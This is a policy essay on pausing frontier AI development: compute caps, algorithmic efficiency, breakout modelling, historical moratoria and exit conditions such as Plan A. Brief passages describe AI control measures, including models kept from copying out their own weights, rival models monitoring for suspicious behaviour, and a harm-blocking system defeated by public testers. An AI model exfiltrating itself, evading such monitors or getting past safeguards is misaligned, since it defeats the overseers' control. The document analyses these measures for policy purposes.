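A rough calculation shows how many deaths a pause could cause by delaying medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent 10% of those deaths, a pause that delayed it by ten years would lead to 60 million more deaths, or about 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If we count only people alive today, and weigh their lives equally, the pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points to save more lives than it lost in expectation.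 If exemptions preserved half the medical benefit, the threshold would be about 0.37 points.

People who put the risk of extinction at 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use, may find either requirement easy to meet. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject the pause even with the exemptions. The numbers also leave out economic gains, other harms from AI and the value of future generations, any of which could change the answer.

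Exemptions work best for benefits that come from specialised systems or from wider use of today's models. Hospitals and companies could keep finding new uses for those models during a pause. But if the greatest medical advances depend on a general model that can plan and carry out research better than human scientists, a medical exemption could preserve them only by permitting the kind of AI the pause is meant to stop.

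## How technical progress weakens a pause

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although it probably took less compute to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, though it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If a new method reaches a certain test score with a third of the compute the old method needs, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old. The larger figure is the run's effective compute.

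### How fast methods improve

Suppose governments adopt the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, developers who obey the cap can match Grok 4 after

$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

Estimates of $r$ vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its author's personal views, gathers the main ones. In 2024 Ho and colleagues put $r$ at 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave 6. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher got 16 or nearly 60, depending on how he averaged his results. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

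| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Plausible range | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI author's best guess, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median result | 16× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | 2.2 |

These times are counted from the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, so about 17 months have already passed. If the true rate is 16×, developers under a cap that began today could match Grok 4 in about ten months. At 3×, they would need a little over four years. They might need less time, because many people think xAI used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

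The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a score falls once some model has achieved it. He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined benchmark. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can distil existing models and already know that the score is possible. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, so they missed most of those gains.

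The data are also thin, since leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Scher's trend lines implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by anything from 2× to 30,000× a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Projecting that fall over a year gives an absurd reduction of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

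A commenter on the *Catch-Up* post argued that its method exaggerates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. But the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026. Lower figures are still common. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2× to 6×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3× to 4×, including one by Amodei.

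If regulators want a cap to stop developers from matching existing models, the catch-up rate is the better guide. If they want to stop anyone from going beyond those models, the slower frontier rate is probably the better guide, because distillation helps developers less there.

### Would a pause slow the improvement?

All these estimates come from years when companies were racing to build better models with ever more computing power. A pause should slow progress in methods by taking away some of that computing power, along with much of the money and the reason to hurry.

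The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared older and newer model designs in small training runs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM design that preceded it. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, newer methods would together make training more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of that gain would come from only two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

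On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs got bigger. If so, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop much of the improvement in efficiency. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating a trend by a factor of 100,000.

Better data may matter more, and much of the work to improve it doesn't require very large training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that much progress would continue under a compute cap.

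Existing models could also do more of the research. The Epoch AI author estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year if AI automated the research completely, though he expects that shortages of computing power would probably prevent it.

Nobody knows how much a pause would slow technical progress. If a threefold gain took two years instead of one, closing the 500-fold gap would take 11 years instead of 5.7. If it took ten years, closing the gap would take 57 years. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10%, but progress may not fall in proportion to effort.

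### Gan's agreement clock

More chips can weaken a pause even if methods don't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps growing.

One country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work:

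$$\text{monthly progress} = \text{own research} + 0.106 \times \text{gap to the leader}.$$

In Gan's example, diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A simpler version with constant research speed shows why. If $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

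$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

times the original lag. With four times as much progress from diffusion as from research, that comes to about 2.

Suppose both countries pause, and the follower later restarts in secret. Computing power doubles every six months in the example, so the later the follower restarts, the faster it catches up. A secret programme needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier if it starts in the first month, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. After two years, the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but inspectors have less than half as long to find the violation.

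Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. A pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a secret breakout that succeeds is worth 3.2. If inspectors find the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both race. With an average of $m$ findings a month, inspectors have a $1 - e^{-mw}$ chance of catching a breakout within $w$ months. Cheating doesn't pay if

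$$e^{-mw}(3.2-1) \le 2.5-1, \quad\text{so}\quad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With 12 months to find the breakout, $m$ has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an $m$ above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires a higher $m$ than that once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

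| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting after a violation takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

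Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes that it would cut the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cheaper monitoring lets the countries keep pace as secret programmes need less time to catch up. The limit of 31.8 months arises only because the planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a secret programme to catch up.

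The months depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by AI Futures Project. He also assumed the follower would always have 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. When he replaced his mild risks with the 80% chance of catastrophe that his simulation gives for a race, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation held only from then until month 10.4.

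Deterrence in the model is also a weak standard. At the start of the pause, inspectors have a 32% chance of finding a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

The general point is more certain than the dates because it follows from the growth of computing power. If that growth also stopped, the catch-up time would no longer shrink, and an initially workable agreement would not expire for this reason. But secret improvements in methods could still shorten the catch-up time, since they let a country do more with the same chips.

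### Breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem. Iran could legally enrich uranium for power stations, and the same centrifuges could make material for a bomb. The negotiators therefore focused on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal's limits. American officials estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and they wanted the deal to extend it to at least a year.

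The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and capped enrichment at 3.67%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons, so a limit set just below weapons grade would have left almost no time to respond. After the United States left the deal, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and in 2023 an American official estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

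An AI regime could set its limits in the same way, by asking how long a well-equipped team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. This breakout time is shorter if the pause comes at a higher capability, because the team has less left to do and better models help it work faster. In Gan's example, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, which leaves about three months for the second half.

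Inspectors with a 10% chance of finding a violation each month would have an 85% chance of finding one within 18 months, but only a 27% chance within three. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and take longer, which would raise both chances. Regulators could also lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips, much as negotiators did by limiting centrifuges.

Breakout time is hard to regain once a capable model exists. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what remained. An AI company could delete a model, but *The Closing Window* points out that the company could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone, partly because developers routinely save many copies during training.

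### Are governments losing the ability to stop?

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may want to restrain AI one day and find that they no longer can. He identifies 15 ways this could happen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one that can survive by itself |
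| Difficult | Untracked chips, new chip factories, training spread across many small sites, failed limits on research, economic dependence on AI, a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to allow inspections, lack of credible penalties |

The worst case is a model that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it, so even a small site could use one to develop better methods. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act before they see a clear signal.

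He doesn't ask them to stop development now. His immediate proposals include tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying it. He would also keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries and fund tools to distinguish training from ordinary use.

The argument is strongest for developments that nobody can undo, such as the publication of a better training method. It is weaker as a claim about governments' overall power, because Barnett's ratings are judgments and some trends may increase that power. For example, monitoring technology could improve, and a serious accident could make intrusive inspections acceptable. Barnett works at MIRI, which supports a halt. Sceptics can also object that a rule to act before the evidence is clear could justify restricting almost any technology, though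 this objection is weaker against the cheaper preparations, such as tracking chips.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose a pause because they fear an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that developers could exploit all at once when the pause ended. Suppose the world's AI computing power grew tenfold during a two-year pause and training methods improved threefold each year. Developers would then have 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 times as much effective compute as when they stopped. If they used it immediately, safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability than without a pause.

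In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress. It was looking for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and hardly resumed until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to the earlier trend before stalling again.

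Other examples of overhang were less convincing. Optical cables improved rapidly after a lull, but the lull came from a difficult design change that required three advances at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that brewers had saved up years of cost reductions, though there are no good figures on their costs. The discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* raised the growth of the American navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but no other great power's navy grew in the same way, and the size of a navy depends more on the threat of war than on shipbuilding technology.

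AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other restrictions, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. Companies also buy less of the technology's main input, so that input improves more slowly.

A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different because its main constraint could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is serious because most pause proposals would let companies keep running existing models, so they would still have a reason to buy chips. It is also unclear how many of the graphs included a pause imposed from outside, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests.

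Still, developers could not use a 90-fold increase immediately. They would first need large runs to test the ideas they had developed during the pause, and many of those ideas would fail. The increase would also be smaller if the pause had also restricted chips and research, or if governments planned a gradual restart. Overhang is therefore a stronger argument against a pause that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date than against pauses in general.

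### Comparing the remedies

Regulators can respond to technical progress in four main ways.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap as methods improve | Keeps legal training below a fixed capability | Soon requires control of very small groups of chips |
| Stop chip growth | Keeps breakout from getting faster and reduces overhang | Better methods still weaken the cap |
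| Limit research | Slows the improvement in methods | Hard to verify and intrusive |
| Pause at a lower capability | Leaves more breakout time | Gives up more benefits, before the danger is clear |

A falling cap is the most direct remedy, but it can't work for long by itself. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP after 5.7 years to keep the permitted capability the same. A single H100 could complete a run of that size in about two months. By then, regulators would have passed the point where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down, beginning with the search for hidden chips.

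Stopping chip growth would help more with breakout and overhang than limiting research would, and it would be easier to verify. But customers would have to share a fixed amount of computing power unless inference-only chips proved workable.

Limits on research would slow the technical progress that loosens a cap. Barnett thinks some such limits would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Better secrecy would also help, especially against a follower that depends on the leader's ideas. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3.

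Pausing at a lower capability makes the other measures less urgent, because a developer who cheats would need more progress to reach dangerous capabilities. But regulators can no longer choose to pause before GPT-6 Astra, and the evidence of danger is usually weakest when a pause would be easiest to enforce. For a short pause, regulators could allow for progress in training methods by starting with a lower compute cap. To offset two years of progress, the cap would have to start 9 times lower if methods improved threefold a year, or 256 times lower if they improved sixteenfold.

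## How a pause ends

A low starting cap can account for technical progress only if regulators know roughly how long the pause will last, and governments have often guessed wrong. In 1958 the United States offered to suspend nuclear tests for one year, but the suspension lasted nearly three. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery, planning to reopen it after two years, but the closure lasted 32.

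### The nuclear test moratorium

President Eisenhower offered in August 1958 to suspend nuclear testing from 31 October, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were preparing to negotiate a permanent test ban. Both sides hurried to test before then. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped as well.

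The nuclear test moratorium rested on a separate promise from each participating government, with no treaty or inspection. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the West did. France, an American ally that had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. His government announced the decision at the end of August and began testing on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion in history.

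The United States answered within two weeks, but only with small underground tests. It did not start a large atmospheric series until April 1962, partly because President Kennedy hesitated to order it. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union the upper hand, but that another series might if the United States didn't respond. He also said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In his view, a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

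An agreement that bans an activity but not the preparations for it gives an advantage to those who prepare. Developers in an AI pause could write training code, collect data and test methods on a small scale, then start a large run the day the pause ended. They would find it easier to stay ready than the American weapons laboratories did, because serving customers would keep their engineers and chips in use during the pause.

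In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. To win the Senate's support, Kennedy's government promised to keep its laboratories strong and to stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. None of the three countries has tested in the banned environments since, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground.

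### Cod and modified crops

Canada closed the northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, after overfishing destroyed nearly all the stock. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work. The government allowed a small inshore fishery in the late 1990s, closed it in 2003 when the cod had not recovered, and allowed another from 2006.

Government scientists regard the stock as critical when it falls below a certain size. In 2023 they recalculated that threshold using records going back to 1954, and it fell by more than half. The stock therefore moved out of the critical category, although it had hardly grown since about 2017. In June 2024 the fisheries minister ended the moratorium and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes. Documents that journalists later obtained showed that her officials had advised her to keep the moratorium.

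Supporters of reopening could point out that the longer records showed more clearly what the stock needs, and that 18,000 tonnes was less than a tenth of a typical year's catch in the 1980s. The government raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. Critics thought the decision was political. An AI regulator could end a pause in the same way, by changing the test score that counts as safe. The change might be correct, but people would be more likely to believe that if the rules for changing the score existed before anyone wanted to resume training.

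The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law, in one of the twelve moratoria that Herzog and Parson compared. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. Their statement was enough to stop approvals. Lawmakers could meet the condition it set, and the new rules applied from April 2004.

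The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2004 the European Commission approved imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn, after national ministers failed to agree. Two years later a WTO panel found that the halt had caused undue delay, though it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

The dispute continued after the approval ended the halt, because labelling rules could not satisfy people who objected to the crops themselves. Since 2015 the European Union has let its members ban the growing of genetically modified crops that it has approved, and more than half have done so. If supporters of an AI pause have different reasons for wanting it, the pause could end similarly, with some countries resuming training and others keeping their own bans.

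### Treaties rarely say when they have succeeded

New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the governments signed no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Because the two governments had not negotiated a replacement, the limits lapsed without anyone having to decide that they were no longer needed.

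*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of eight agreements: the original START treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone agreements. None specifies a goal that, once met, would allow its members to end the agreement. Most instead describe how a country may leave.

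Several arms control treaties allow a member to leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Ten years later, it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many members still don't accept that it left. The Washington Naval Treaty required no reason for leaving, only two years' notice, which Japan gave in 1934, ending the treaty in 1936.

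An AI agreement has a greater need for a stated goal because its members would give up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous development until it can proceed without the risks that worry them. Finke quotes three of their conditions for ending the halt: a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with "due caution". Each condition would need a much more precise definition before two rival governments could agree that it had been met.

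### Testing a relaxation condition

A relaxation condition is a stated requirement for raising or lifting a limit. Finke assumes a compute cap that rises in steps, so meeting a condition might only allow somewhat larger training runs. He proposes four tests for these conditions.

- Accuracy asks whether the condition shows that the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it cheaply and opponents of AI try to block it.
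- Verifiability asks whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met, using evidence they all trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty asks whether a government keeps a realistic way out if it changes its mind.
- Precedent asks whether similar conditions have worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about sovereignty.

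| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal on notice | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
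| No exit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Finke gives expert consensus and other evidence of progress in safety a single rating, so those two rows are the same, but they would work differently. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject its estimate if they weighed the dangers differently or were more cautious than the experts. They might more readily accept a council that only judged whether researchers had solved a list of problems fixed in advance.

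Safety tests are less open to opinion, but a system can pass them before it is safe. Finke describes a system for blocking harmful answers that withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, none of whom could defeat it on every test question. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on every question within five days. A pause that depended on the first test would have ended even though the system could still be defeated.

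Other possible conditions for ending a pause would require researchers to explain all of a model's outputs through concepts people can understand, or to prove mathematically that the model will not cause certain harms. Many developers think such proofs are impossible in practice. If they are right, requiring one would amount to a ban.

A pause could end after a period without accidents. This condition seems easy to check, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident deliberately, and safe use of today's models is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe. A fixed term is the easiest condition to check but the least informative, because it can end without any improvement in safety. Developers who expect the limit to expire can use the time to prepare to race.

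Even an agreement with no exit clause could end. International law lets the members of a treaty end it at any time if they all agree. One member might also argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, for example because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members.

### Five years and four months

Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

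Finke models his approach on the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments promised to study the problem, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, so Finke would reverse the order, setting limits first and deciding the exit conditions later. By then people would know more, including how the limits were affecting safety research.

A member could also leave by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short, as 72% of the 86 international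 agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

The calculation assumes a run that needs a whole frontier data centre, but under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, about 770 H100s could reach the limit in a month. An outsider could fit those into an existing building, and four months' notice would leave the members waiting while the outsider overtook them. A member could also prepare before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

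### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed schedule for a pause and its end. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China follow Plan A, the group's preferred policy, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their deal, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030. The group says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

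| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries agree to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
| 2030 to 2035 | Development resumes in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| 2035 to 2040 | The ceiling stays at the level of top human experts while people and AI models work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Once they have confirmed that it is safe, the countries relax the rules and allow superintelligence |

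The last step depends more on safety than on the date. *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes confirmed safety as a precondition for the relaxation in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the story moves on to superintelligence so soon afterward mainly for narrative reasons, and that people should wait until 2100 if, according to their trusted AI models, it will take that long. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text.

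Before 2040 the plan does not require anyone to trust the models completely. They would run in guarded data centres with connections too slow for a thief, or the models themselves, to copy the weights out. Models from other companies and countries would monitor them and report suspicious behaviour to people. The authors think these measures could control models at the level of top experts but not superintelligence, so the plan sets its capability ceiling at top-expert level.

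#### Why not simply stop?

AI Futures Project also considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. According to quotations in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, the group takes this option seriously but thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It points out that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. If the race will eventually resume, the group would prefer a planned restart under good conditions to a chaotic one. It says people should prefer Plan S if they think both that the deal would be stable and that more capable models would not help much with safety research.

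Astral Codex Ten adds that the two countries might miss about 1.5% of the world's chips. The group estimates that a secret project using all of them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal should achieve its aim before then. Koopmanschap and Barten expected investigators to miss about 5% of chips. A secret project would then have more than three times as much computing power and would probably need less than a decade.

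The main objection to Plan A is that it makes a collapse more dangerous, because by 2035 the world would have far more chips than today and models close to superintelligence. The guide quotes the group's own estimate that, without limits, going from models that surpass top experts to superintelligence would take only two months. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats the five-year pause in its model as a test of the plan, since growing computing power makes secret progress faster every year.

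Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the importance of this problem depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster race after a collapse can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10%, and a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented explosive acceleration, building so many chips could raise it a great deal.

AI Futures Project proposes a plan under which the chips would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each country could then quickly threaten the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips to stop its rival from taking them. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It would require both governments to put their most valuable equipment within a rival's reach and to destroy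 it during a crisis. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that expanding data centres is a good idea only if this threat and the monitoring are both reliable.

### Ending too early and never ending

If a pause ends too early, much of what people gave up for it is wasted. Developers may resume with more chips and better methods but without the safety research the pause was supposed to allow. If a pause never ends, people may lose the benefits of AI permanently, and governments may keep powers of inspection long after the danger has passed. An endless pause also does nothing about pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

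One way to choose a length is to ask what another year would gain. If better AI would prevent 10% of deaths, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.073 percentage points to break even. As an invented example, suppose that resuming immediately would carry a 10% risk, and that safety research halves the remaining risk every three years. After $t$ years, the gain from waiting one more is

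$$10\% \times 2^{-t/3} \times (1-2^{-1/3}),$$

which falls below 0.073 points after about 14 years. If advanced AI would also remove other dangers that carry a 0.1-point risk of extinction each year, the best time to resume is after about 11 years. If research only halves the risk from AI every ten years, and those other dangers are left out, the pause should last about 32 years. If research makes no progress at all, waiting for a later restart gains nothing, and the choice is between accepting the 10% risk and never resuming.

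The agreement also has to last that long. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, it has a 57% chance of lasting 11 years but only a 19% chance of lasting 32. A very long pause may therefore collapse before its planned end.

### Who has to prove what

Governments will often disagree about whether to end a pause, so it matters what happens if they don't reach a decision. Those who want to extend the pause have to persuade the rest if it expires unless members renew it, but the burden shifts to those who want to resume training if it stays in force until members lift it.

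Suppose two countries review a pause every few years, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to continue it. If both must agree to renew the pause, it has a 49% chance of surviving one review and a 12% chance of surviving three. If both must agree to lift it, those chances rise to 91% and 75%, even though the countries' preferences are the same.

New START was set to expire unless the parties extended it, while the whaling moratorium stays in place unless three-quarters of the votes cast support resuming commercial whaling. The Antarctic mining ban will also continue past its 2048 review date unless members agree on a replacement.

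Finke's proposed pause expires after five years unless its members agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the pause to expire. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the burden on those who want to resume training. That suits people who think a mistake would be irreversible, but a government that sees no way out has more reason to cheat or refuse to join.

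The burden of proof is especially heavy in AI because a pause stops people from training the models they would need to test fully. Whether they have to prove that such a model would be safe or that it would be dangerous, they will probably fail. Whoever sets the default may therefore decide whether the pause ends, unless the rules allow supervised experiments that could change the parties' minds.

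### Raising the limit in stages

Staged increases provide some of that evidence. If a cap started at 10²⁴ FLOP and rose tenfold at a time, developers would pass the size of Grok 4's training run at the third increase. Inspectors could study the models trained at each stage before allowing the next. Progress within a stage also depends on training methods. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, a tenfold rise in the cap would give developers 30 times as much effective compute. A regulator who wanted effective compute to rise only tenfold would therefore raise the cap by a factor of about 3.3.

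Stages also make secret preparation less valuable. When a pause ends all at once, a developer that is ready six months before its rivals can go straight to the most capable model it can build. In a staged restart, the same developer reaches the next limit six months early and then has to wait. Companies would therefore fight less intensely over any single decision, though they would still press for each increase. Regulators might also approve, in small steps, an increase they would have refused all at once.

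If each stage depends on safety, companies have a commercial reason to do safety research, but also a reason to train their models to pass the tests. Governments' incentives depend on whether they move together. In Plan A, both countries raise the ceiling at the same time, so the leader cannot advance until its rival is ready, which gives the leader a reason to share safety methods. But the country that is behind could delay on purpose, to stop the leader from pulling further ahead or to get something in return.

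A regulator can lower the cap again if a stage goes badly, but the models trained under the higher cap will still exist. Keeping those models in monitored data centres until the next review would make it more practical to reverse the increase.
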